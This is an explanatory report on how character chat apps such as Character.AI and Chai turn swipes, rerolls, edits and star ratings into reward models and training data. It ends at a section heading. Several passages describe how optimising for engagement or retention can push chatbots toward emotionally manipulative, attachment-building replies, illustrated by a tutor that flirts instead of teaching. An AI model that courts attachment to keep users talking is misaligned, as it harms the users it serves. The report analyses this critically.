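# Swipes, rerolls and star ratings in character chat apps as training data

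## What swipes, rerolls and star ratings record

In character chat apps, a person exchanges written messages with an invented character, such as a detective, a ship's captain or a sympathetic friend. A large language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue, writes the character's side. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA, opened one of the best-known apps, Character.AI, to the public in September 2022. Its users can write their own characters and publish them for others to talk to. A competitor, Chai, had millions of daily users by 2023, according to the company's own paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023).

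A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so it can give many different replies to the same message. A user who dislikes a reply can request another, which is called a reroll (the button may read "retry" or "regenerate"). On many apps, the user does this by swiping sideways from one reply to an alternative, which the model may write on the spot. When the user types an answer, the alternative on screen becomes the kept reply and the story continues from there. Some apps also ask for a star rating of a single reply, commonly from one to four stars.

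Companies can store swipes, rerolls and star ratings and train on them. Each is a small, unpaid judgement that a user made during a conversation they had chosen to have. The worry is what this training rewards. A user may keep a reply because it helps immersion, the absorption in a fiction whose character stays in role and whose story holds together. They may also keep it because it has emotional pull, meaning that it makes them feel desired, needed, guilty or attached, and so inclined to go on. The stored data contain rather little, which limits what a developer can learn from a swipe about the user's reason.

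### From a message to a stored record

In an example turn, a user playing a stowaway tells the ship's captain that the map is missing. The app sends the model the captain's description, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model returns reply A. The user swipes and sees reply B, swipes again and sees reply C, then responds to C.

Users can do more than swipe. SillyTavern's *Chatting*, a manual page for a role-play interface, also lists editing the character's words, having the model continue its last message, and branching into an alternative story. With some models, a user can click one word of a reply, choose one of the model's alternatives for it, and regenerate everything after it. Caveduck, another character app, tells users that they can go back to the previous answer if they dislike the new one, and that its AI learns from their edits.

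*PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023), a collection of role-play chats, describes a swipe on Character.AI as discarding the current reply and prompting for a new one. The discarded reply is no longer part of the story, but the service can keep it. The documentation for *cai* (pkg.go.dev, 2024), an unofficial program for connecting to Character.AI, gives an idea of the format. Each turn has an identifier, an author, a creation time and a list of "candidates", which are versions of the reply. Each candidate has its own text and creation time, and markers for whether it is final and whether a safety filter cut it short. A separate field identifies the primary candidate, and the app can send the server a request to change which one is primary. When a user edits a reply, the request includes the candidate's identifier and the new wording.

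Those fields describe traffic between the server and the app, so they do not show what Character.AI copies into a training set. They would still be enough to reconstruct most of the captain's turn. The creation times put A, B and C in order, and a primary candidate that is not the newest would suggest that the user had gone back to an earlier reply. The filter mark is also useful, since a user may have left A only because it broke off mid-sentence. The candidate fields do not record how long each reply stayed on screen or how far the user read.

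Irvine and colleagues describe a flatter format at Chai. Their dataset holds 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, so a chat appears once for every turn the chatbot took. For each reply, the dataset records the turn number, how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a regeneration, and any star rating.

Both formats differ from an ordinary chat log. Volunteers gave Gosling and Dale nearly 26,000 conversations from Character.AI, along with the characters' descriptions and greetings. A developer can train a model to imitate such dialogue, but also needs the rejected replies to learn what users turned down.

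### Comparisons, yes-or-no labels and scores

A developer can turn the captain's scene into three kinds of data.

| Kind of data | What the turn yields | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | C over A, C over B | Any order between A and B; how much better C was |
| Yes-or-no label | A no, B no, C yes | Which reply the user preferred among those with the same label |
| Score | Nothing, unless the user also rated a reply | How the unrated replies would have fared |

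A comparison takes the form of a preference pair, which is two replies to the same conversation with one marked as better. *Research in the Wild*, a talk on training methods (Geng and Lambert, 2026), gives the standard layout as a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. Swipes fit this layout easily. If a user swipes past replies A and B and keeps C, then C is the chosen reply in two pairs, one with A and one with B. The swipes don't show whether the user preferred A or B. Although B came later, the user rejected both, and B could well have been the worst of the three.

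Yes-or-no labels apply to each reply separately. Irvine and colleagues label a reply 0 if the user regenerated it and 1 if not. This can overcount approval, because a user who finds a reply dull may just keep typing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) instead uses a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, and lists alternatives such as a thumbs up, the mood of the user's next message, or a return to the chatbot the following day. It recommends signals that are plentiful, unambiguous and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Rerolls are plentiful but can be ambiguous.

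Scores carry the most information per reply. A four-star reply and a one-star reply differ by more than a four-star reply and a three-star one, but a preference pair records only which reply was preferred. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues point out in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. They also concede that scoring takes more effort than ranking, which adds noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people. Star ratings are also scarcer, since Chai asks for one on only 5% of replies. A developer may also discard the extra detail, as Irvine and colleagues do when they reduce the stars to a yes or no depending on whether the rating reached a set level.

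### Turning a choice into a number

Most uses of this data go through a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict how well a reply will be received. It reads the conversation and a candidate reply and returns a single number. To fit it to preference pairs, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives C the score $r_C$ and A the score $r_A$, the predicted probability that a user prefers C is

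$$P(C \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_C - r_A)}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C scores 1.2 and A scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives C a probability of 0.69. The loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the user's choice, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 0.37. If the scores were reversed, C's probability would be 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which widens the gap between C and A, and it makes larger adjustments when the prediction is more wrong. The same calculation applies to C and B. No term compares A with B, so the reward model's ranking of those two comes from patterns in other people's conversations.

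The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding five to both changes nothing. This gives comparisons an advantage over yes-or-no labels, because anything A and C share cancels out, such as a tedious plot or a user who rerolls everything. If the same two scores had to predict labels directly, the model would give C a reasonable 0.77 chance of a yes, but it would also give A a 0.60 chance when the true label was no, for a loss of 0.91. Training would lower A's score, and part of what the model learned from that might be about impatient users or difficult scenes rather than the quality of replies.

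The pairs are not independent evidence, however, because C over A and C over B both come from one decision to stop at C. A user who swipes nine times before settling produces nine pairs, and unless the developer corrects for it, that decision counts nine times as much as one made after a single swipe.

### From the number to the chatbot

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. The chatbot writes N replies, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Irvine and colleagues chose this method because it was quick to set up and let them test their reward model before trying anything more ambitious. It takes extra computation for every message, and the app has to wait for whole replies before it can show one. Latent Space reports that Chai makes its messages appear all at once for this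 reason.

Fine-tuning on kept replies changes the chatbot itself. The developer collects the replies that users answered and trains the chatbot to predict their words, the same kind of exercise that first taught it language. Only C from the captain's scene goes in. A and B are filtered out, so the chatbot never learns what was wrong with them. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on training from human preferences, describes a version called rejection sampling, in which a reward model does the filtering. An undated engineering blog, *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, describes swipes as an implicit form of rejection sampling, with the user as the filter. It mentions hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of swipe and vote data a day but does not name the platform, so the figure is hard to check.

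Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes use of the rejected reply and needs no separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and changes what goes into it. In place of a reward score, each reply gets a number for how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it than a frozen copy from before training:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

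Here $x$ is the conversation, $\pi$ the chatbot in training, $\pi_0$ the frozen copy, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how strongly the method keeps the chatbot close to the frozen copy. Lowering the loss raises the probability of C relative to A. Since the method needs two replies to the same conversation, it can't use a lone star rating or "not rerolled" label until the developer pairs that reply with another.

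Reinforcement learning from preferences uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. All three kinds of data can be used this way, since all three can train a reward model. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* describes a set-up in which the chatbot does not change while people are talking to it. Engineers collect logs, update the reward models, train the chatbot offline, release it and start again. Over several rounds, a slight preference in the data can grow into a marked habit in the chatbot.

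### Seeing replies one after another

All these methods can use a pair of replies regardless of how someone came to compare them. Developers worked them out largely using judgements from people who saw the alternatives together. In a careful example of this approach, Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour to write a prompt, read up to four replies from different models, and rate each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100. They told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants why they had preferred the winning reply.

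A user who swipes has much less information. When they leave A, they have not seen B, so they are weighing A against a guess about what the model might write next. When they reach C, they can answer it or move again, with the other replies no longer in view. Many people presumably stop at the first reply that is good enough. Suppose this user would accept anything worth six out of ten, and A was worth three, B four and C six. The two resulting pairs, C over A and C over B, are correct. But the next reply might have been a nine, and if C had come up first there would have been no pairs. Data from such users would be fairly good for showing what to avoid but poor for telling an adequate reply from an excellent one, because the two would seldom appear in the same pair.

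Swiping out of curiosity distorts the record more. Some users like reply A but swipe to see what else the captain might do, then answer C because it is on the screen. Their record looks the same as that of a user who hated A. Users also lose patience, and after six swipes they may settle for a reply worse than the first.

Going back to an earlier reply is therefore better evidence of preference than stopping at the last one. A user who sees all three replies and returns to A before answering has passed over B and C after reading both, and has made an extra movement to do so. Stopping at C may reflect only inertia, even on an app where going back is easy. A developer who has each reply's creation time and a marker for the kept reply could identify the cases where users went back and give them more weight.

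A person who has to ration swipes has a reason to accept a reply they would once have rejected, so pairs from before and after a swipe limit do not measure quite the same thing. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Added a Daily Swipe Limit. Here Is What to Do*, a post on a consumer website and not a strong source, reports that Character.AI began to cap daily swipes in March 2026 and to ask users at the cap to pay or upgrade. The post's writer had sometimes used eight or nine swipes on a single message. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns more generally that even small changes to an interface can noticeably alter the amount and type of feedback that an app collects from behaviour.

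The absence of a swipe or reroll is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with users who copy a chatbot's answer. It treats a copy as the result of both liking the answer and being moved to act, so a missing copy may mean that the user disliked the answer or that they were satisfied and did nothing. A reroll usually needs both dissatisfaction and the energy to act on it, so a reply with no reroll may have pleased the user or just not bothered them enough to act. Comparisons come only from turns in which somebody asked for a second reply, so they overrepresent restless users, scenes the model handles badly and long chats. In the conversations that Gosling and Dale gathered, the median length was 10 turns and the mean about 40, with one chat running to 11,491, so a minority of very long conversations accounts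 for most of the turns in which a swipe could occur.

Recording how people read replies might recover some of this information. In experiments with replies shown side by side, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movements and gaze were more informative about which reply a person preferred than reply length was, and that people were more likely to prefer a reply the further they had read into it. An app that logged reading this way could distinguish a user who left a reply after four words from one who finished it and then looked for more, but it would also monitor its users much more closely. Filtering is a simpler remedy, and *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* describes user preference data as inherently noisy and in need of heavy filtering.

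Filtering cannot recover the reason for a choice, because a swipe doesn't record one. The user may have preferred C because the captain kept his voice, while in A he lapsed into modern slang, or because in C he begged the stowaway not to leave him. Either way, the developer gets the same row, with C chosen and A rejected. Character.AI once put buttons for giving a reason beside its star rating, which helps a little with ratings but doesn't explain swipes. Asking people directly also has limits. When Kirk and colleagues asked people what had mattered in their choice of a model, the answers only weakly matched what the same people had said they valued before the conversations, though the researchers say the task's design may partly explain this.

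## Character.AI's swipes and star ratings, 2022 to 2026

LaMDA, the model Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on at Google, ranked its own candidate replies by how people would probably judge them. Shazeer recalled in a 2023 podcast interview, No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken*, that De Freitas started it as a side project called Meena, in the 20% of the week that employees could spend as they liked. De Freitas persuaded colleagues to help him and to lend him their allotted computing time.

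LaMDA wrote several candidate replies to each message and dropped any with a poor predicted safety score. It then ranked the rest with a formula that Google published in 2022:

$$\text{score} = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Each $P$ is the predicted probability that a paid rater would give the reply that label. With invented numbers, an empty "That sounds nice" might get 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of 3.15. A vivid reply that made little sense might get 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, for a score of 3.0, so it would rank below the empty one. A coherent and particular reply, at 0.85, 0.9 and 0.5, would rank above both with 3.95. Google decided what made a reply good when it chose the labels and weights, and the raters only applied the labels.

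Users of Replika, a companion app, could vote a reply up or down. The app's developers have described using a model to predict these votes and ranking candidate replies by the predictions. A reply can earn an upvote by making sense, being funny or making a lonely person feel wanted, and a single predicted vote doesn't let developers weight these qualities separately.

### Stars, reasons and arrows

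In its first year, Character.AI collected both scores and comparisons. Users could rate a reply from one to four stars and then click one of three to eleven buttons to explain the rating. They could also swipe or press a right arrow to get a new reply, and press a left arrow to see earlier ones.

A swipe gives the user a new reply at once, while a star changes nothing on the screen, so users need some other reason to rate replies. Character.AI gives creators one in *Character Book*, its guide to writing characters, which says that user feedback will "slowly influence" a character's responses. The guide lists four influences on a reply: the character's written attributes, its "training" from conversations, the persona the user has set up, and the conversation so far. It gives star ratings as its example of training but does not explain whether they change one character or the model behind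 all of them.

According to descriptions of the site from mid-2023, which cited a company help page called "Training a Character", a rating mainly affected the character that received it but also had some effect on the system as a whole.

Character.AI could have produced that pattern in several ways. It could have saved a character's best-rated replies and given them to the model as examples each time someone opened that character, without changing the model itself. It could have trained a small add-on for each character. Or it could have trained one shared model on all users' ratings. A shared model's input includes the character's description, so training on a well-rated reply from a pirate changes the model's replies as a pirate more than its replies as a nurse. To a user, the rating would seem to affect only one character, even though it had changed the model that every character uses.

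The third method seems the most likely to be the main one because there are so many characters. Users had made over 18 million by the time TIME published *Noam Shazeer*, a 2023 profile. Most can't have collected enough ratings to learn from separately, but a shared model can apply what it learns from one pirate character to another. In *Character.AI*, a page of personal notes on how companies train characters, lin-guanguo takes the similar view that the company trains one model to become any character from a description, with star ratings and message edits as the learning signal. This is an outsider's reconstruction, as lin-guanguo describes the company's technical disclosure as minimal.

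Users could easily have thought a character was learning from them when no training had taken place. The reply a user keeps becomes part of the text the model reads before it writes the next one, and language models tend to continue in the style of what they have just read. A user who swipes until a pirate character gives a curt reply will probably get curt replies for a while. In 2023 this would not have lasted long. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview with one of the company's investors, Shazeer explained that the model could take in only a few thousand tokens, so a "lifelong friend" remembered about the last half hour. Users' reports that their ratings worked are therefore weak evidence about training.

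### What the company said about user data

Chai published its method and test results in 2023. Character.AI's statements from the same period are shorter and much less specific.

The earliest statement came from a staff member, Bello (2022), who used a December thread to correct people who assumed that Character.AI ran on OpenAI's models. He wrote that the company had "trained/aligned" its own models from scratch and that its beta was already producing more than a billion words a day. "Aligned" refers to the later stage of training, when developers shape the behavior of a model that has already learned to produce language. Ratings and swipes are most useful at that stage, but his remark shows only that the company controlled it, not that it used ratings or swipes there.

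In March 2023 Sarah Wang of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that the firm was investing in Character.AI and that she would join the company's board. *Investing in Character.AI* (Wang, 2023) described a "data flywheel" that was already operating: users had billions of interactions with characters, Character.AI fed these back into its model, and the model improved as more people used it. As an incoming board member, Wang was in a good position to know this, but she was also justifying the investment, and a data loop that rivals can't copy makes a company more valuable. Her description also doesn't establish that Character.AI trained on swipes, because "interactions" could mean only the text of chats.

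The following month, the hosts of No Priors asked Shazeer whether developers would run out of writing to train on. He answered that roughly ten billion people each produce something like 10,000 words a day (which works out to 100 trillion words in total), and that many of them would soon be saying a lot of those words to AI systems. He expected much of this to end up as training data, "in privacy preserving ways I would hope". A developer who wants chats for their volume of text doesn't need to know which reply a user preferred.

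Shazeer, Character.AI's chief executive, made his clearest remark about feedback in September 2023. In a discussion with Wang about why the company built both its own model and its own app, he said one advantage was that "we get to pull in lots of user data as feedback". This confirms that the company used data from users to judge or improve its product. He did not specify which data, or whether the company trained the model on them or only used them to choose between versions of it.

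TIME wrote in its profile that conversations on the site "help the chatbots learn faster". The magazine makes this remark itself rather than quoting someone. It appears in a passage about the cost of serving millions of people for free, and TIME presents the learning as something the company got in return.

### Shazeer's case for following users

Shazeer thought users should decide what the product was for. He told No Priors that when a large company gives its assistant one personality for the whole world, the assistant has to avoid offending anyone and so ends up boring. If people can invent as many characters as they like, no single character has to please everybody. He also believed the technology had more uses than any company could think of in advance, and that users "often" knew far better than its makers what they wanted from it.

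In the interview with Wang he also argued that a team building for one purpose, such as therapy or teaching, is tempted to write special rules that don't carry over to anything else. He wanted a product that would push his team towards general improvements: making the model smarter, making it "what people want", and serving it cheaply to a great many people. Friendship and entertainment suited this plan because a fictional friend is allowed to make things up, while a medical app would have to be very careful about false information.

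As evidence that people were getting something out of it, he said that users who sent at least one message on a given day were active for about two hours on average. He called this "a great metric" of value but admitted that the value was hard to pin down. The average excludes visitors who sent nothing, and a minority of very heavy users can raise it a lot. A long session could also mean either that a user is enjoying a story or that they find it hard to leave. Neither interviewer pressed him on this, and both had a stake in the company: Wang sat on its board, and one of the podcast's hosts had invested in the same funding round.

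Letting users decide what an app is for is different from training on their swipes, and the first does not by itself justify the second. Suppose a woman opens a language tutor to practise Italian for twenty minutes. The tutor's first reply corrects her verbs. She swipes, and in the second reply the tutor says he has been thinking about her all day. She answers that one. She came to practise Italian, but the preference pair records that she chose the flirtatious reply over the correction, and a model trained on many such pairs would get worse at teaching her. Shazeer's argument supports training on swipes only if people's choices from one message to the next agree with the purposes they would state if asked. He did not argue in either interview that they do, and people could spend two hours a day on the app whether or not they do.

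Another problem with pooling the data is that the people who supply the most have the most influence on the shared model. Someone who swipes 60 times a day contributes as many comparisons as 30 people who swipe twice, unless the developer limits how much each person counts. "It's up to individuals to figure out what provides value", Shazeer told TIME, and that works well when each person writes their own character, but a shared model can't be fitted to each individual.

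The company overruled its users on sexual conversations, which it continued to cut off after 123,000 people had signed a petition against its filters. "If users are looking for porn, they need to do it somewhere else", Shazeer told TIME. He also said the company designed its characters not to encourage self-harm. But he approved of people using characters for emotional support and relationships, which he told No Priors was "just terrific", and he told TIME he hoped the products would "facilitate and enhance real human connection".

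Wang came closer to describing emotional pull as a goal. She praised Character.AI for being able to optimise its model for "a conversational empathy that captures and holds the consumer's attention". If the company set out to do that, a reply that kept someone talking was by definition a success. But Wang was writing as an investor in an announcement, and her phrase doesn't prove what the engineers measured.

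### Outside models and Kaiju

Until 2024 Character.AI did both main stages of training itself. Pre-training, the more expensive stage, teaches a model language from an enormous quantity of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using far less data. In 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and hired some of its staff. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of engineering case studies, puts the number at 32 researchers, including the whole pre-training team. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $2.7 billion in cash, according to AI Engineer's *Character.ai*, a profile on a conference website.

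In a statement that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog that August, Character.AI said it would make greater use of other companies' models alongside its own, because many more pre-trained models had become available since it started. It said this would let it "devote even more resources to post-training" and to new features.

The statement does not mention user data, but the change probably made such data more important to Character.AI. Any competitor can start from the same open model, but it can't get Character.AI's several years of records of which replies people kept in role-play, which are useful in post-training. The company could even use old records to train a new model, because a preference pair is only text and doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. But the old records would become less useful. If the old model often made mistakes about who was holding the sword, thousands of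 pairs will train the new one to avoid a mistake it may never make. None will cover the new model's own mistakes, so the developer needs new swipes after each change of model.

Character.AI called its own family of models Kaiju. According to AI Engineer, the company began shifting towards open-source models in 2025 and documented Kaiju's engineering during that shift. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) summarised the company's blog post that November. The models came in sizes of 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Most of the design choices Ellis describes made the models cheaper to run. One of them reduced the memory used for each word of a conversation but lowered scores on some tests of general ability, which the company accepted because the savings mattered more for its purposes.

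Ellis states directly that Character.AI used feedback from users to train its models. In this account, before release, each model went through a safety and alignment process that included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples, and "reinforcement learning based on user feedback". The account is a secondary summary, however, and Ellis does not specify which feedback signal or algorithm the company used.

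PPO could have drawn on stars, swipes or both. DPO, which some engineers loosely count as reinforcement learning, trains on pairs of replies, and swipes would be the obvious source of those. "User feedback" could also mean reports of harmful replies. Those would fit most naturally into a safety process, since a swipe past a dull reply doesn't show whether the reply was safe.

| Record | What it did | Who says so |
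|---|---|---|
| Star ratings | Slowly influenced a character's replies | Stated by the company in *Character Book* |
| "User data", unspecified | Served as feedback | Stated by the company's chief executive in Shazeer and Wang |
| "Interactions", unspecified | Went back into the model | Reported by an investor, Wang |
| Edits to a character's messages | Served as a learning signal | Reported by lin-guanguo, an outsider |
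| "User feedback", unspecified | Trained Kaiju by reinforcement learning | Reported by Ellis |
| Swipes and kept replies | Unknown | *Character Book* gives only stars as its example; Ellis names no signal |
| Whether users came back | Unknown | Nobody cited here links it to Character.AI's training |

Users almost certainly swipe far more often than they rate, so swipes are the largest supply of data, but their use is also the least clear. Character.AI could record swipes and had good reasons to use them, so it plausibly trained on them. The summary of the Kaiju post adds some support, but the evidence is not conclusive.

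*Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* bears on many of these questions, but it describes an unnamed platform. It shows that engineers working on chatbots have considered training for retention, but it is not evidence that Character.AI did so. Its use of the word "swipes" is not a good reason to connect it with Character.AI, since the familiar products it mentions when introducing the feature are ChatGPT and Gemini. Besides fine-tuning on kept swipes, the post describes reward models that predict how many more turns a conversation will last, and others that predict whether the user will return the next day or the next week. Engineers could add such scores together and choose the weights that best predict seven-day retention. The post treats A/B tests as the final measure of a model, because a version that looks better to professional writers may not increase engagement.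 It describes rewards based on retention as experimental.

There is better evidence that the company tested different versions of its service on real users. When users complained that their characters had become dull and that the filters kept interrupting, a spokesperson told 404 Media that some of them might have encountered a test environment that behaved differently. The spokesperson also called the complaints valuable and promised to pass them to the product team, but did not say what measure the company used to choose between versions. That measure would matter as much as any training signal, because choosing between models by how long people chat can favour emotional pull even if no swipe ever enters the training data.

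### Charging for swipes

Swiping was free for more than three years. That began to change in December 2025, when Character.AI introduced an in-app currency called Charms. Users could earn Charms through daily check-ins and sets of small tasks called quests (Anderson, 2025, *Character.ai Launches Charms to Enhance User Experience*).

The following March the company announced on its Discord server that it would limit several features for free users, starting with swipes, audio playback of messages and the button that makes a character continue. Subscribers to the paid tier, c.ai+, would not face these limits. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the announcement on 11 March, along with the company's explanation that it had to manage its computing costs. A week later PiunikaWeb added a screenshot of the new prompt, which appeared when a user ran out of swipes for the day and offered more for Charms, or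 unlimited swipes with a subscription. Users on Reddit complained that the cap covered all their chats together rather than applying to each character separately. A figure of ten swipes a day circulated widely but was unconfirmed.

By July 2026 people could apparently buy Charms with money. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms of service, found that Character.AI had added wording about a bonus for a first purchase. The March announcement did not list ratings among the first features to be limited, and it is unknown whether another control has replaced the four stars or, if so, when.

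A cap on free swipes changes who supplies the preference pairs. Suppose that, of 100 users, 95 use the app for free and swipe ten times a day, while five subscribe and swipe 40 times. The subscribers make 200 of the 1,150 daily swipes, or 17%. If the company limits free users to five swipes a day, the free total falls to 475 and the subscribers' share rises to 30%, even though subscribers swipe no more than before. A model trained on the new data would lean further towards the tastes of people who like the app enough to pay for it.

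The free users who get round the cap are also atypical. eesel AI's *Character AI pricing in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, lists ways to earn Charms, including logging in every day, turning on notifications and posting to the app's feed. A person who does these things can keep swiping, while someone who opens the app once a week has fewer ways to earn another reply. So the extra comparisons come disproportionately from people who were already attached to the app or who use it more because of the rewards.

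The cap may make each swipe better evidence that the user disliked the reply, because people with only a few swipes left are less likely to use them out of curiosity. The developer gets fewer but more reliable judgements from free users, and a larger share of all judgements comes from devoted users.

In the same year the company replaced several older models with a set called PipSqueak 2. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* described a Reddit thread in which employees asked for feedback on it and received about 1,000 comments, nearly all hostile. The top comment called the model "way over dramatic". Another user told 404 Media that it narrated action but seldom took part in the dialogue. Comments like these explain why users dislike a model's responses, which swipes do not, but they come from a small and angry part of the audience.

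The "over dramatic" complaint doesn't establish that Character.AI trained on kept replies. Users may keep the replies with the most feeling in them, which would make a model trained on those replies more dramatic, but Character.AI had also changed its models and added new content filters, and either could have altered the writing. Its swipe records from this period would also be hard to interpret. A free user who has run out of swipes and gets a melodramatic reply can only answer it, edit it, pay or leave. If they answer, a developer who uses yes-or-no labels will count the reply in the new model's favour.

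## Chai's reward models trained on rerolls and ratings, 2023

In March 2023 Chai published most of the details that Character.AI kept private: which user records Chai trained on, how it turned them into labels, and how conversations changed when it tested the resulting models on live users. The models are now very old, and Chai has since moved on to other methods, but Irvine and colleagues still give the most detailed early public account of training on rerolls and ratings. They also compared both signals with a simpler one, whether the user kept talking.

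William Beauchamp, Chai's founder and a co-author of the paper, had learned early to judge a chatbot by how long people stayed. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, he recalled that nobody wanted his first bots, which offered news and recipes. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. He decided that people wanted conversation for its own sake, with something that answered at once and didn't judge them. Someone who leaves a recipe bot after a minute may have found what they needed, but when conversation is the product, a short visit looks like a failure. The paper likewise assumes that people who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and return more often, and it doesn't examine whether they might do either for another reason.

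### A small model that picks the replies

The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, further trained on novels and other literature. Irvine and colleagues found that training on standard dialogue datasets made the replies bland. *lit-6B*, a page about this version by the vendor PromptLayer, lists light novels, erotica and annotated literature among the training texts. The chatbot therefore probably favoured drama and romance before any user had rerolled a reply.

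The reward model was far smaller than the chatbot. In most of the tests it was the smallest version of GPT-2, an older language model, with 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot. Chai replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that gives a probability that the user would find a reply engaging. After some early tests, Chai set the model's input to the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or roughly 200 words, so its scores did not take into account anything earlier in the story.

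Chai used this model for best-of-four selection, so users saw only the highest-scoring of four replies. Beauchamp told Latent Space that, in the simplest form of the idea, there is no point in sending a reply if the model predicts that the user won't answer it.

Yes-or-no labels partly reflect impatient users and difficult scenes, and this set-up reduces that weakness. The four candidates all answer the same message from the same person, so anything the reward model has learned about that person's impatience should lower all four scores by a similar amount. Only the ranking of the candidates matters here, and it stays much the same.

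Best-of-four also limits how far selection can change a chatbot's character. If the reward model ranked every reply the chatbot might write to a message, the best of four random draws would fall, on average, at the 80th percentile. So selection can make a fairly common kind of reply much more common, but a kind the chatbot hardly ever writes will seldom be among the four. Methods that retrain the chatbot itself do not have this limit. According to its own timeline, Chai Research released its best-of-four system in March 2023 and a chatbot trained with PPO that May, with DPO following in 2024.

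### What Chai counted as a bad reply

Chai Research reported in a company blog post that its app served more than 70 million replies a day, with about 11 in each conversation. The company wrote that no single measure defines an engaging reply, so its team looked for signs of a bad one instead.

| Signal | Share of replies | Number per day | How Chai read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroll | About 20% | 14 million | The user rejected the reply |
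| End of conversation | About one in 11 | 6 million | The last reply may have ended the chat |
| Edit | 3% | 2.1 million | The user was typically very frustrated |
| Star rating | 1% | 700,000 | How much the user liked the reply |

Rerolls outnumbered ratings by 20 to one, which largely explains their appeal to developers. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies, so if the two figures describe the same period, users ignored about four in five requests. Those who answered may have been unusually pleased or annoyed.

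Chai assumed that people edited a reply after several rerolls had failed. This is doubtful, because a user may also edit a good reply to change the colour of a coat or move the plot along. The blog post describes edits as a signal, but the paper reports no test of a reward model trained on them.

The shares in the table are more useful than the totals. Irvine and colleagues put Chai's audience at "millions of daily users", but the company's own timeline gives 500,000 for October 2023, seven months later. With 500,000 users, 70 million replies a day would be 140 per user, although non-paying users in October 2022 could send or receive only 70 messages a day. At least one of these figures probably counts something different from the others.

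Chai turned the signals into three kinds of label. The continuation label counts a reply as good if the user sends at least a threshold number of further messages. With a threshold of one, only the last reply in each conversation is bad, while a threshold of two makes the last two bad, on the theory that a conversation may start to fail before the user gives up. (The paper's formula labels one reply both good and bad, but the surrounding explanation makes the intention clear.) Chai found that two worked better than one and that raising the threshold to four or eight didn't help.

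The continuation label counts against a reply whenever the user stops chatting, whatever the reason. People leave because their bus has arrived or they are falling asleep, and with millions of examples much of this error should average out. Error from the daily message limit is less random. Chai's records show a spike in chats that were 70 messages long, caused by non-paying users who used their whole daily limit on one chat. Unless the company removed those chats, which the paper does not mention, the reward model was trained on replies labelled as dull only because the app had stopped the user from answering.

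The no-reroll label counts every reply that the user didn't reroll as good, even one so dull that they closed the app. Chai also tried combining the two labels, so that a reply counted as good only if the user didn't reroll it and the conversation continued.

The star label calls a reply good if the user gave it at least S stars, where the developer chooses S.

None of these labels compares the reply a user kept with the ones they swiped past. Chai's 2023 results are therefore evidence about rewarding replies that users didn't reject, which differs slightly from rewarding the reply a user keeps.

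### Measuring conversations of very different lengths

Chai ran an A/B test on each reward model for about twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. Some users got the plain chatbot and others got the same chatbot with best-of-four selection, and the company compared the two groups' mean conversation length. A reward model that beat the previous best went on to a month-long test of retention among new users, with at least 10,000 people in each group. In the blog post, a retained user is one who sent at least one message on day 30. According to the post, Chai didn't use this test for every model because it was expensive and a bad model could spoil the app for many people before the month was up.

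A few very long conversations made averages unreliable. On 25 October 2022, users had 531,044 conversations on Chai. Half lasted ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% went beyond 500 and 0.1% beyond 5,000. The roughly 530 conversations in that last group add at least five messages to the average for the whole app, so one test group could appear to beat another because it happened to include a few more of them.

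Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This made the averages steadier but left out the heaviest users, for whom emotional attachment is the greatest concern. The cut-off can also lower the average when chats get longer. If a new reward model extends a 95-message chat to 120 messages, that chat is no longer counted and the average falls. The percentage increases in conversation length that the paper reports therefore apply to short and medium-length chats, and don't show what happened to very long ones.

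### Thirty days with each label

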